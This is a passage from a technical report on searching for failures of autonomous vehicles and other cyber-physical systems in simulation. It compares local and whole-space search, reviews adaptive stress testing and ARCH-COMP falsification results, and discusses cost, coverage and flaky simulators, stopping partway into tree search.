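# Searching for failures of autonomous systems in simulation: the whole space or the neighbourhood of known failures

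## The search problem and the two ways of searching

Failure search in simulation is a way of testing autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, robots and aircraft collision avoidance software, before anyone relies on them. A tester runs the system in a simulated world and looks for disturbances that lead to a collision or another breach of a safety requirement. Road and flight tests are not enough, because provoking failures there is dangerous and a mature system fails so rarely that a test fleet may never encounter one. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, can establish the absence of failures, but that it often scales badly and cannot in general handle neural networks with millions of parameters. Search can handle much larger systems, but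 it cannot prove that they are free of failures. If it finds a failure, engineers can replay and study it, and if it finds none, they gain some confidence in the system.

A tester can search among all the runs that the simulator allows, or start from one run that already failed or nearly failed and look for failures close to it.

### A car, a crosswalk and a pedestrian

Much of the research on this choice uses one small scene, set up by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). A car drives at 25 miles per hour towards a crosswalk on a two-lane neighbourhood road while a pedestrian crosses. The system under test is the driver, pilot or controller whose failures the tester seeks. Here it is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead.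 The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, so the car brakes and stops at the crosswalk. The model ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road.

At each time step the search chooses a disturbance, which consists of six numbers. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road. The other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian, two in position and two in velocity. The simulator moves the pedestrian, adds the errors to the measurements, smooths the result with a filter, passes it to the driver model and moves the car. A rollout repeats this process from the initial state until a failure or a time limit T. Testers usually treat the driver as a black box, observing how it responds to inputs without using its internal workings.

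E is the set of states that count as failures. At the crosswalk, E contains the states in which the car and pedestrian collide. For aircraft, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the near mid-air collision, in which two planes pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A state can belong to E even if the system is not at fault. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) examines nine simulated collisions between a commercial self-driving truck and a vehicle that cut in ahead of it. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The researchers attributed the other five to the truck's planning software.

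A probability model, written p, also describes how plausible each disturbance is. The crosswalk study uses a bell curve centred on zero for each of the six numbers, so that on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensors are accurate. Koren and colleagues concede that a real pedestrian would react to the car, and they leave a better model to later work. For the truck, Warner and colleagues set the spread of the position errors, which grows with distance, to an upper bound that a safety specification might impose, rather than measuring a sensor. They argued that a sensor that meets the specification should do at least as well. A "likely" failure in their results is therefore likely with the worst sensor the specification permits, but not necessarily on the road.

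The crosswalk scenario is useful for seeing how a search works, but it is a poor guide to how hard it is to find failures in a product, because the driver there is weak. Its designers acknowledge that it can fail when a person moves quickly off the kerb. When Warner and colleagues put the Intelligent Driver Model into their truck scenario and drew the noise at random from p, it crashed in 40.1% of runs. The commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000 runs.

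### The most likely failure

Finding some failure is often too easy to be useful. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment: no driver could avoid the collision, and an engineer learns little from it. Their method, adaptive stress testing (AST), therefore looks for the most likely failure. Let s₀, s₁, … be the successive states of the simulation and x₀, x₁, … the disturbances, and let the rollout end at step n. The problem is to

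maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ ∈ E.

The product assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent. A sensor that misplaces a pedestrian for a whole second may have a single fault, but at ten steps per second the formula treats this as ten independent errors and gives the episode a far lower probability than it really has.

AST hands this problem to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves its choices by trial and error so as to collect the largest total reward. Rewards add up while probabilities multiply, so the method uses logarithms. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the reward at each step as:

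- 0, if the state is in E;
- minus infinity, if the time limit has passed without a failure;
- log p(xₜ | sₜ), at every other step.

Take two imaginary collisions, each three steps long. One needs disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and its logarithms sum to −5.99. The other needs three disturbances of probability 0.1 each, for a sum of −6.91. The collision with one rare jolt scores higher than the one with three moderately odd moments, as it should, since the products are 0.0025 and 0.001. Both score infinitely better than a rollout in which nothing goes wrong. (Readers who look up the formula will meet it with the opposite sign in Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Taken literally, that version would reward unlikely disturbances, and the text around it makes clear that they intended the reverse.)

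In practice nobody uses minus infinity, because a learning algorithm then cannot distinguish a near miss from an uneventful drive. The 2019 crosswalk study instead subtracts 10,000 points for a rollout without a collision, plus 1,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian at the end. A rollout that ends with them two metres apart loses 12,000 points and one that ends with them five metres apart loses 15,000, so the search favours rollouts that come closer to a collision. The study also replaces the log-probability with a penalty that grows as a disturbance moves further from its average.

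Without the distance term, the reward can steer the search away from failures. Koren and Kochenderfer point out that a mature system fails only under a run of unlikely disturbances. The per-step reward favours likely ones, so an algorithm that has not yet found a failure may learn to avoid unlikely disturbances and never find one. Once it has found a failure, the same reward helps it find a more likely one, which is an early reason to think that a known failure is useful.

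### What a simulator has to offer

AST requires only three functions from the simulator. INITIALISE resets it to a starting state. STEP applies one disturbance, advances time by one step, and returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the new state lies in E. ISTERMINAL reports whether the rollout has ended, either in a failure or at the time limit. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) keeps essentially the same interface. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the AST formulation to ships and distinguishes variants of the method by how much internal state the simulator exposes.

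The disturbances supply all the randomness, so the same sequence of disturbances from the same start always yields the same rollout. A tester can therefore return to the situation at step 40 without access to the simulator's memory, by resetting the simulator and replaying the first 40 disturbances, though the replay takes time. Lee and colleagues needed this method for a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, which they received as a compiled program with hidden internal state. The method is essential for local search when the simulator's state can't be saved or loaded, because it lets a search branch off from the middle of a recorded failure.

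### How many rollouts there are

Koren and Kochenderfer ran one version of the crosswalk for 50 steps of a tenth of a second. At six numbers per step, that makes 300 numbers, each of which can take any value in a continuous range. Even if a tester allowed only three levels for each, say low, zero and high, there would be 3³⁰⁰ rollouts, or about 10¹⁴³. Halving the time step, as they did in a harder version of the same five seconds, gives 600 numbers and about 10²⁸⁶ rollouts. For comparison, the 2,000 random runs of the truck simulator took Warner and colleagues a little over 26 hours, or 47 seconds each.

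Nearly all of these rollouts are uneventful, and many differ only in ways that don't affect the car, so nobody needs to try them all. But the number of rollouts grows exponentially with the length of the scenario, so any feasible search covers only a tiny fraction of them, and whether it finds failures depends on which ones it tries.

### Three goals

The right fraction depends on the tester's goal. Corso and colleagues distinguish finding any failure, which they call falsification, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Recent work also aims to find many kinds of failure. Finding one likely failure, finding many kinds of failure, and estimating the probability of failure call for different searches.

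The most likely failure gives engineers something to repair. Koren and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that it also provides an upper bound, since no other failure is more likely. The bound applies to each rollout separately and does not limit how many other failures there are. A thousand distinct failing rollouts, each half as likely as the most likely one, are together 500 times as likely as that one, and a search for the maximum would pass over all of them.

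An engineer who wants to fix a system before release needs to find the different kinds of failure, which requires a definition of "kind". *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) sorts the crashes of a car on an obstructed track by the obstacle it hits. *Dynasto* (2026), a test generator for automated driving, describes each failure as a sequence of events between the two vehicles involved and clusters those sequences. The AST reward is a poor guide for this goal because, as Lee and colleagues say of their own version, once the algorithm has found a failure, all further effort goes into raising that failure's likelihood. Other targets can also narrow a search. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports tests of a four-legged robot where failure meant an average error above 0.7 in following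 a commanded velocity. A rival method, BAMS, concentrated its search near that threshold and often missed the severe failures.

Regulators and certifiers need the probability that any failure occurs, which is the total of p over all failing rollouts. Drawing rollouts at random from p gives an unbiased estimate, but when failures are rare, almost every run ends without one. Importance sampling draws from another distribution q, under which failures are common, and gives each failure the weight p/q. If q makes a rollout a thousand times more frequent than p does, that rollout gets a weight of one thousandth. Corso and colleagues state that this works only if every failure that can happen under p has some chance of being drawn under q.

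The truck study shows that a method can do well on one goal and badly on another. After training, AST produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about 2 cents per collision. A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model to imitate the noise that leads to failures. It produced a collision in only about 3% of runs, at 52 cents per collision, but its collisions were more varied, whereas AST tended to repeat a single pattern. Its collisions were also more probable, with an average log-probability of −1,491 against −2,870 for AST. AST is meant to maximise likelihood, so this is a poor result for it, although limits on simulation time kept both the tuning and the training short. A tester who needs one collision quickly would choose AST, while one who needs variety would pay more for the diffusion model. Both methods choose the noise to cause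 crashes, so neither percentage is the truck's failure rate.

### Searching everywhere and searching nearby

A whole-space search can try any rollout that the simulator allows. It need not be random, and may use its own results so far to choose where to search next. A local search tries only, or strongly favours, rollouts similar to a given one, called the seed trajectory. The seed trajectory may be a recorded near miss, a scenario that an expert designed, or a failure that an earlier search found.

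The two ways of searching are easy to combine. Corso and colleagues describe methods in which one routine explores the whole space for promising regions and another looks for the best rollout within a region. Koren and Kochenderfer do something similar in the crosswalk example. They observe that a wide search has trouble reaching the same result reliably in so large a space, because it covers so little of it. They therefore treat the failure it finds as a good guess and search similar trajectories for a more likely failure, using a method that trains a policy backwards along the original failure.

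The objection to local search comes from the same research group. Koren and colleagues grant in the 2021 paper that a bias towards a known failure could hide failures unlike any already known. They consider this a minor concern for a tester who wants one likely and instructive failure, but potentially a critical flaw for one who wants the total probability of failure. Importance sampling can estimate that total only if every possible failure has some chance of being drawn. A search that stays near its seed trajectory gives some failures no chance, and reweighting the samples cannot correct for their absence.

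### What counts as near

"Similar" has at least three meanings here, and they can disagree.

Two rollouts may be near in their disturbances, which the tester measures by adding up the differences between the two lists of 300 numbers, entry by entry. This distance is simple to compute but is a poor guide to what happens on the road. The crosswalk driver ignores a pedestrian who is outside the road, so an error of a few centimetres in the measured position can decide whether the car starts to brake at a given step. Two almost identical lists may therefore lead to a stop in one rollout and a collision in the other. Conversely, large errors in the measured velocity of a pedestrian still on the pavement leave the car's behaviour unchanged. Some simulators give the tester no way to produce rollouts that are near in this sense. Lee and colleagues controlled theirs through integers that seed its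 random number generator, and neighbouring integers produce unrelated disturbances. Two rollouts of such a simulator can begin identically, but the tester cannot make a small change to a rollout's disturbances.

Nearness in states compares the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. It is closer to what an engineer means by "similar", but harder to define, because a state may mix metres, metres per second and the on-off settings of a warning system. Lee and colleagues note that no distance measure is obviously right for such a mixture. *Dynasto* removes near-duplicates from its recorded failures using a distance threshold, which it bases on about 100 scenarios that people sorted by hand into similar and distinct.

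The third meaning concerns scenario parameters, such as where the pedestrian starts. Koren (2021) observes in *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* that designers often care about a family of scenarios that begin slightly differently. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) extended the INITIALISE function to accept a chosen starting state. Failures carry over to neighbouring scenarios to varying degrees. When Koren and colleagues moved the pedestrian's start from two metres to four metres from the centre of the car's lane, their search found different collisions. When Warner and colleagues moved the point at which the other vehicle cuts in by five metres either way, the noise policy they had already trained caused a crash in all 200 runs.

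In the rest of this report, the neighbourhood of a trajectory means the rollouts close to it in one of these three senses, with the sense specified where it matters. The question throughout is what a tester gains and loses by searching only this neighbourhood. Such a search will probably need less computation and be more consistent, meaning that repeated searches more often find equally good failures, but it will probably have lower coverage, the share of possible failures that it reaches. Whether the gains outweigh the loss depends on whether the system's failures lie close together or far apart, which no tester knows beforehand.

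## Measuring consistency, cost and coverage

A tester who chooses the measure after seeing the results can usually find one on which their preferred search does best. In the truck study, adaptive stress testing found more collisions per run, while diffusion-based sampling found a wider variety of collisions. Testers should therefore choose the measures, the budget and the number of repetitions before the first run.

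### A competition with fixed rules

Much of the public data on consistency and the number of simulations a search needs comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition. Its falsification category compares tools that search for inputs that violate a stated requirement. Under the rules in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), each team runs its tool ten times on each requirement, because most of the algorithms make random choices. A run fails if it reaches 1,500 simulations without finding a violation. The organisers also report results for uniform random testing as a baseline, since a search that uses earlier results to choose new inputs ought to do better than one that doesn't.

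One benchmark is a model of a car's automatic transmission, where the search controls the throttle and the brake. Requirement AT1 is that the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds, and AT2 is that the engine stays below 4,750 revolutions per minute for the first 10 seconds. Most tools guide the search with a robustness value, which measures how far a rollout is from violating the requirement and is negative when the rollout violates it. For AT1, the value is 120 minus the highest speed in those 20 seconds, so a rollout that peaks at 112 scores 8 and one that peaks at 123 scores −3.

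The teams run the experiments on their own machines and submit the inputs they found. Khandait then replays the inputs in separate checking software, which tests whether they lie in the permitted range, whether they violate the requirement, and whether the reported robustness value agrees with the verdict. The checker could not confirm some violations reported by FalCAuN, a tool that examines signals only at discrete moments, because of what the signals did between those moments. Another disagreement arose because the file format rounded a throttle angle just under 61.2 degrees up to the forbidden value of 61.2. The check is independent of each tool's code but not entirely of the contestants, because Khandait also belongs to a competing team. The checker doesn't yet support every model.

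The table gives some of the 2026 results. In CCx, the search controls the first of five cars in a line, and each gap between neighbours must stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. The AT1 and AT2 rows come from the part of the competition where teams choose how to describe their inputs, and the CCx rows come from the part with a fixed input format. The last column is calculated from the published results using the formula below.

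| Requirement | Search | Successes in 10 runs | Published mean simulations | Simulations per success, failed runs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 | Uniform random | 10 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| AT2 | ForeSee | 7 | 52.4 | 695 |
| AT1 | Uniform random | 0 | none | undefined |
| AT1 | ForeSee | 8 | 472.6 | 848 |
| CCx | Uniform random | 6 | 396.7 | 1,397 |
| CCx | FlexiFal | 10 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| CCx | ForeSee | 10 | 102.3 | 102 |
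| CCx | ATheNA | 3 | 46.7 | 3,547 |

ForeSee combines a tree search over the parts of a requirement with gradual improvement of the inputs. It succeeds on AT1, where random testing never does, but does worse than random testing on AT2. Failures of AT2 are easy to find by chance: Part-X, a tool that divides up the input space and estimates how much of it fails, gives a failing share of 9% to 18%, so random testing should find a failure every six to eleven simulations. For AT1, its upper estimate is 0.07%. Testing a new search only on requirements like AT2 would show very little about how well it works, so every comparison should include a random baseline.

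The tools do not all compete under the same conditions, and Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner. CRLFal and FlexiFal support only the fixed input format, and the organisers copied their results into the other table. CRLFal also stops after 100 simulations, and ConBO-LS spreads one budget of 1,500 simulations over all of a model's requirements.

### How often a search succeeds

At the usual 95% confidence level, ten successes in ten runs rule out only true success rates below 69%. A search with a 69% success rate would succeed in all ten runs about once in every 40 sets of ten. Eight successes in ten, ForeSee's score on AT1, are consistent with any rate from 44% to 97%, and random testing's zero in ten is consistent with any rate up to 31%. To show a success rate above 95%, a tester needs 72 successes with no failed runs.

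Comparing two searches takes more runs than most people expect. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, which describes a benchmarking platform for optimisation algorithms, warn that four successes in 15 against none in 15 is not a significant difference at the 5% level. On AT1 the gap between ForeSee and random testing is large enough to be significant, since a split of eight to nothing would occur less than once in a thousand times if the two were equally good. On AT2 the success rates alone don't show that random testing is more reliable. All three failed runs belong to ForeSee, but even if the two methods were equally good, one of them would have all three failures among the 20 runs about one time in five.

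*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists five successes in ten for ForeSee on AT1. A year later the count was eight on the same benchmark. A difference of that size arises by chance in about a third of such comparisons, so the two counts alone are weak evidence that the developers improved the tool.

A success count also treats all failures alike. A tester who wants the most likely failure needs to know how much the log-probability varies from run to run. Suppose one search returns failures with log-probabilities between −125 and −120 in all ten runs, while another also succeeds in all ten but ranges from −300 to −110. The second found the most likely failure, but a tester who can do only one run should prefer the first. Papers that report only the best result of several runs omit this variation, and the best result also improves with the number of runs,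 whatever the search.

Hansen and colleagues distinguish two ways to account for quality when comparing searches. In a fixed-budget comparison, each search runs the same number of simulations and the tester compares the quality reached. In a fixed-target comparison, the tester chooses a quality in advance, such as a log-probability of at least −150, and counts the simulations each search needs to reach it. Hansen and colleagues prefer the fixed target because a result such as "search A reaches it in a third of the simulations" is easy to interpret. Knowing that one search reached a robustness value half as large as another's doesn't tell the tester how much harder that value was to reach. A single run can be used for many targets if the tester records when it reached each one. It is difficult to choose a target before anyone knows what the system's failures look like, but a short pilot search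 can supply one, provided that its results are left out of the final comparison.

### What a success costs

The competition's published mean covers successful runs only. A tool that gives up often can therefore look fast. To correct this, imagine a tester who restarts the search until it succeeds, and let p be the probability that one run succeeds. On average (1 − p)/p runs fail before the first success, so the expected cost is

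mean cost of a successful run + (1 − p)/p × mean cost of a failed run.

Hansen and colleagues derive this formula and show that, when p is estimated from the data, it reduces to the total number of simulations in all runs divided by the number of successes. *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) includes the cap in its formula for the same quantity, so each failed run counts as exactly the capped number of simulations.

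For ForeSee on AT1, the success rate p is 0.8 and a failed run uses 1,500 simulations. The average number of simulations per success is therefore 472.6 + 1,500 × 0.2/0.8, or about 848, nearly twice the published mean of 472.6. In 2025, with only five successes, the average was 406.2 + 1,500, or about 1,906. That is more than double the later figure, although the lower published mean for 2025, 406.2, suggests a faster tool.

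Counting the effort spent on failed runs can reverse a ranking. On CCx, the published means make random testing look almost three times as fast as FlexiFal, a tool that approximates the system with a decision tree. Once the four failed random runs are counted, FlexiFal takes less effort per success. ATheNA, whose users write part of its guidance by hand, has the lowest published mean of the four searches listed for CCx but by far the highest effort per success.

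That last number needs careful interpretation because it depends on when unsuccessful runs are stopped. ATheNA's three successes took 46.7 simulations on average, with a median of 52, so none took more than 88. If the team had restarted the tool after 100 simulations, and the early part of each run had gone the same way, ten runs would have used about 840 simulations for three successes, or 280 per success. Hansen and colleagues warn more generally that the formula probably makes a tool look worse than it is when organisers impose a cap for the benchmark's sake and fewer than half the runs succeed. Designers should tune and report the stopping rule as part of the search.

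The estimate is also uncertain because p is uncertain. If ForeSee's true success rate on AT1 is 97%, a success takes little more than 510 simulations, and if it is 44%, about 2,350. The estimate of 848 lies between these figures, and the range is so wide that the 2025 result also falls well within it. When no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero, so the only reportable result for random testing on AT1 is that 15,000 simulations found no failures.

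The figures in published tables do not always follow the stated rules. Khandait and colleagues report that ConBO-LS succeeded in one of ten runs on another requirement, CC4, with a mean of 1,387.3 simulations and a median of 1,500. The mean and median would be equal if they covered only the successful run, so they must include runs that hit the cap. It is safer to compare simulation counts recomputed from the individual runs, where the researchers have released them.

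### Choosing the unit of cost

The number of simulations is a good measure of computation when each simulation takes about the same time. Simulation length varies between the competition's benchmarks, since the pacemaker model runs for 10 simulated seconds and the chasing cars model for 100. Local search also makes it vary within a single benchmark. If a method starts at step 40 of a 50-step failure, it simulates only the last ten steps, so 1,000 rollouts take 10,000 steps. A whole-space search with 500 full rollouts takes 25,000 steps. The local search therefore runs twice as many rollouts but simulates less than half as many steps.

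This saving requires a simulator that can save and load its state. If the tester has to reach step 40 by replaying the first 40 disturbances, each rollout takes all 50 steps and the local search needs 50,000. Readers can't tell which case applies when a paper reports "iterations", and in reinforcement learning an iteration may also mean a whole batch of rollouts between policy updates. Simulation steps, including replayed ones, are a fairer unit.

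Counting steps still leaves out the work done between simulations. When Part-X ran on the competition's benchmarks, simulation took between 39% and 96% of the running time, depending on the requirement, and the tool's own calculations took the rest. GLLMPro, a newcomer in 2026, asks a large language model to propose inputs, and it violated AT1 on the first simulation in all ten runs. Its simulation count excludes queries to the language model and any proposals that the tool discards before simulating them. The prompt also kept the original signal names, and a language model can use a name like "throttle" to make a good first guess at how to break a speed limit. A count of simulations does not adjust for such prior knowledge.

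Step counts also leave out human labour. ATheNA's team wrote a guiding function for each requirement by reverse-engineering the model, and FlexiFal's developers chose the size of its initial data set by trial and error. With a fast simulator, this work can take longer than all the computing. With the truck simulator, at 47 seconds a run, 1,500 simulations take almost 20 hours, so a few hours of an engineer's time may be well spent. Wall-clock time and money capture more of this than step counts do, but they depend on the hardware, the degree of parallel computing and current prices, so another team can't easily reproduce them. It is therefore sensible to report steps alongside either time or money.

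Local search also needs a seed trajectory. If an earlier whole-space search found the seed, the local search's rollout count should include the rollouts from that search, even those from unsuccessful runs. A tester who already has a recorded near miss can use it as the seed, which makes the total much lower.

### Coverage of the inputs

Coverage is harder to measure than cost because it depends on what the search did not try. One approach is to measure how well the rollouts fill the space of possible disturbances, whether or not they end in failure. Corso and colleagues describe two such measures.

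Dispersion is the size of the biggest hole in the samples, measured as the radius of the largest ball in the space that contains no sample. Since one remote hole can dominate the result, some testers use an average instead. They lay a grid over the space, find the distance from each grid point to the nearest sample, and cap each distance at the grid spacing. They then divide the distances by that spacing and subtract their average from one. The result is 1 when there is a sample at every grid point.

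Star discrepancy measures how unevenly samples cover a space. It is the largest difference, for any region, between the fraction of the samples that fall inside it and the fraction of the space that it occupies. In practice, testers approximate it by dividing the space into boxes. It approaches zero when every region contains samples in proportion to its size, and one when all the samples coincide.

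A search that combines even coverage with local sampling can have low dispersion but high discrepancy. Suppose a tester varies a single disturbance between 0 and 1, spreading ten rollouts evenly over the range and placing another 90 very close to a known failure. No point in the range is more than 0.05 from a sample, so the dispersion is as low as it would be without the other 90. But a tiny region around the failure holds 90% of the samples and almost none of the space, so the discrepancy is about 0.9. Dispersion is more useful for checking whether the search has left a gap, because discrepancy penalises a local search for deliberately concentrating its samples.

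Both measures become nearly useless for long rollouts. The crosswalk scene has 300 numbers per rollout. If each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two rollouts is the largest difference in any one number, a single rollout in the centre of the space gives a dispersion of 0.5. Each rollout accounts for a cube with sides twice the dispersion, and a million cubes can fill the space only if each has at least a millionth of its volume. Even a million rollouts, placed as well as possible, therefore cannot bring the dispersion below 0.477, which makes it hard to tell a careful search from a careless one.

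For this reason testers often measure coverage of the simulation's states instead, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, which take far fewer numbers to describe. But many states are unreachable. For example, no disturbance will make a braking car travel at 90 miles per hour. Coverage may therefore level off far below 100%, so testers can't rely on a high figure to tell them when to stop. Corso and colleagues describe tracking growth instead, meaning the gain in coverage per additional sample, and stopping when it becomes small. This rule suits a search that explores the space widely. A local search also stops gaining coverage, often very soon, because it keeps returning to the same neighbourhood, so its low growth is no reason to think that the remaining states are unreachable or safe.

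### Coverage of the failures

Input coverage, even when complete, does not distinguish a region full of collisions from any other region. Testers can instead measure how varied the discovered failures are by defining a distance between failures, grouping those that lie close together, and counting the groups. If a search returns 200 collisions that all belong to one group, it has found many versions of one kind of failure and missed the others, a problem called mode collapse.

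The number of kinds of failure depends on how close two failures must be to count as the same kind. With a strict threshold, 200 slightly different collisions count as 200 kinds, and with a loose one they count as a single kind. The number also rises with the number of failures found, so a search that returns 1,000 collisions will usually show more kinds than one that returns 20, even if its collisions are less varied. A fair comparison therefore draws the same number of failures from each search, or gives each search the same budget and treats finding more failures as part of its success. Testers should set the threshold using examples sorted by hand, as *Dynasto* did, and should do so before they know which search it favours.

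Nearest-neighbour distances avoid the threshold. The tester measures the distance from each failure to the most similar other failure, then averages these distances. A low average suggests near-duplicates. But if a search finds ten quite different kinds of failure twice each, every failure has a near-duplicate, and the average is nearly as low as for 20 copies of the same collision. The average distance between all pairs would distinguish these two cases, though it can also be high when a search finds only two kinds of failure that are far apart. It is best to report the number of groups and the distances together.

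These measures don't show what share of all the kinds of failure a search has found, because the total is unknown. A search that finds five kinds may have found all of them or only five of fifty. A partial solution is to pool the failures from several different searches, group them, and calculate the share of the groups that each search found. This shows whether a search misses failures that the others find, and it is probably the most informative way to compare a local search with a whole-space one. It can't account for failures that every search missed.

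### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a tester draws N rollouts at random from p, the probability model of the disturbances, and none fails. If each rollout fails with probability f, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)^N, or about e^(−Nf) for small f. This chance is 5% when f ≈ 3/N, so the tester can be 95% confident that f is at most about 3/N. The commercial truck planner did not crash in any of 2,000 random runs, so under that noise model its chance of a crash in that scenario is at most about 0.15%, at the same confidence level.

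Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, under which the probability that f is at least f₀ is no more than 2e^(−2Nf₀²). For the truck it gives a bound of 3%, twenty times weaker than the first calculation. The gap is wider for rarer failures. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million rollouts, a tester needs three million runs without a failure by the first calculation and about 1.8 trillion by Hoeffding's. Running the truck simulator three million times, one run after another, would take around four and a half years.

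The 3/N rule requires independent rollouts from the distribution the tester cares about. A directed search meets neither condition, because it chooses each rollout based on the last and deliberately favours unusual disturbances. If it finds no failures in 2,000 attempts, that is encouraging, perhaps more so than 2,000 random runs without a failure, but the tester can't use the rule to bound the failure probability. Sampling independently around a seed trajectory does allow a bound, but only on the probability of failure in that neighbourhood.

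A small upper bound on the failure rate does not mean that failures are absent. Random testing found no violation in 15,000 simulations on AT1, so at 95% confidence at most 0.02% of the input space violates the requirement. Yet ForeSee found violations on AT1 in eight of ten runs. The bound also applies only to uniformly drawn inputs. Real drivers don't produce such inputs, and they may press the throttle to the floor far more often.

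### Failures that do not repeat

All these measures assume that the same disturbances produce the same rollout, but in many driving simulators they don't. Engineers call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on another with nothing changed. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, trace the variation to rounding in floating-point arithmetic, the order in which parallel threads finish, delays in messages between software components, and differences in how long a neural network takes to respond. Small differences accumulate over a rollout until one run ends in a collision and the next in a near miss.

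Measured rates of flakiness vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) mentions 1% to 5% of flaky tests, which its researchers dropped from their data set. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reported significant variation between identical runs of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, and named collisions and a heavily loaded computer as major contributors. Variation caused by collisions is a problem for failure search, which tries to produce them. Valle and colleagues report that Amini, Naseri and Nejati, in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), found soft flakiness, in which reruns give different scores, in 4% to 68% of generated tests, and hard flakiness, in which the verdict itself changes,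 in up to 74% in some configurations. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested CARLA and a second simulator, MetaDrive, and found 43.6% of their benchmark scenarios flaky. The rates depend on the simulator, the scenario and the definition of a failure, so testers have to measure flakiness on their own system.

Flakiness can make a search record failures that rarely recur. If each of 1,000 disturbance sequences leads to a collision in 1% of reruns, a search that tries each once will record about ten failures. An engineer who replays any of them will almost always see the car stop safely, because the search selected the sequences that happened to fail when it tried them. The search can also discard a sequence that fails three times in ten because it passed the one time it was tried.

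A flaky simulator affects local search most, because local search depends on returning to a known rollout. If the tester reaches step 40 by replaying the first 40 disturbances, the simulator may produce a different situation each time, so the search may not be exploring the neighbourhood of the known rollout. A tester should rerun a seed trajectory several times before building on it. Ten reruns are a modest check, because even if all ten pass, the sequence may still fail in up to 26% of runs, by the same reasoning as the 3/N rule.

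This variation also distorts the measure of consistency. According to Valle and colleagues, Amini and colleagues showed that rerunning tests can materially change both the scores a randomised search obtains and the number of failures it detects. Part of the spread between ten runs of a search may therefore come from the simulator rather than from the search's random choices. A tester can separate the two by repeating the search with the same random seed. The search then makes the same random choices, so any remaining difference must come from the simulator or the system under test.

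When a failure occurs in only some runs, it matters whether the variation comes from the system or the simulator. Valle and colleagues studied two systems. The first is an industrial elevator controller that assigns lifts with a genetic algorithm, a randomised optimiser. Its simulator is deterministic, so a failure that occurs in one run out of five comes from the controller, and passengers would encounter it at about that rate. The second is a small rover in the Gazebo simulator. Most of the variation there comes from the simulator and the messaging software around it, so a failure that can't be repeated may have nothing to do with the robot.

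As a remedy, they adapt delta debugging, a technique that removes pieces of a failing input and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. In a flaky simulator, a single rerun cannot show whether the shortened input still fails, so they repeat the runs and compare the results statistically, postponing some repetitions to save time. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. The researchers attribute this to removing parts that added random variation but did not contribute to the failure.

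## Searching all possible rollouts

A whole-space search starts with no known failure and has to find the first one. The main methods differ in what they carry over from one rollout to the next. Random sampling carries over nothing. Tree search keeps a record of the rollout openings it has tried, deep reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of a neural network, and go-explore keeps a pool of situations to return to.

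### Random sampling

In Monte Carlo sampling, the tester draws every disturbance from p, runs the rollout to its end, records the outcome and starts again. The method needs no distance measure, no tuning and no access to the simulator's state. The rollouts can run in parallel because none depends on another.

Random sampling doesn't get better at finding failures as it runs. If one rollout in a million fails, finding a failure takes a million rollouts on average, and after 900,000 rollouts without one, it still takes another million on average.

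Some studies use "random" to mean drawing disturbances uniformly from the permitted range instead. This produces violent swerves much more often than a bell curve centred on zero, so it tends to find failures sooner, but many of those failures are very improbable. When a paper reports that a new method beats random search, it's worth checking which kind of random search was used.

### Tree search

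Monte Carlo tree search uses earlier rollouts to decide how to begin the next one. In the version that Lee and colleagues built for the ACAS X prototype, each node of the tree represents the list of disturbances applied so far, and the root represents the empty list. Each iteration starts at the root and follows existing branches until it reaches a list that is not yet in the tree. It adds a node for that list and completes the rollout with random disturbances. It then uses the total reward to update each branch on the path, which stores the average reward of the rollouts that went through it.

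At a node s, the search takes the branch x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c × √(log N(s) / N(s, x)).

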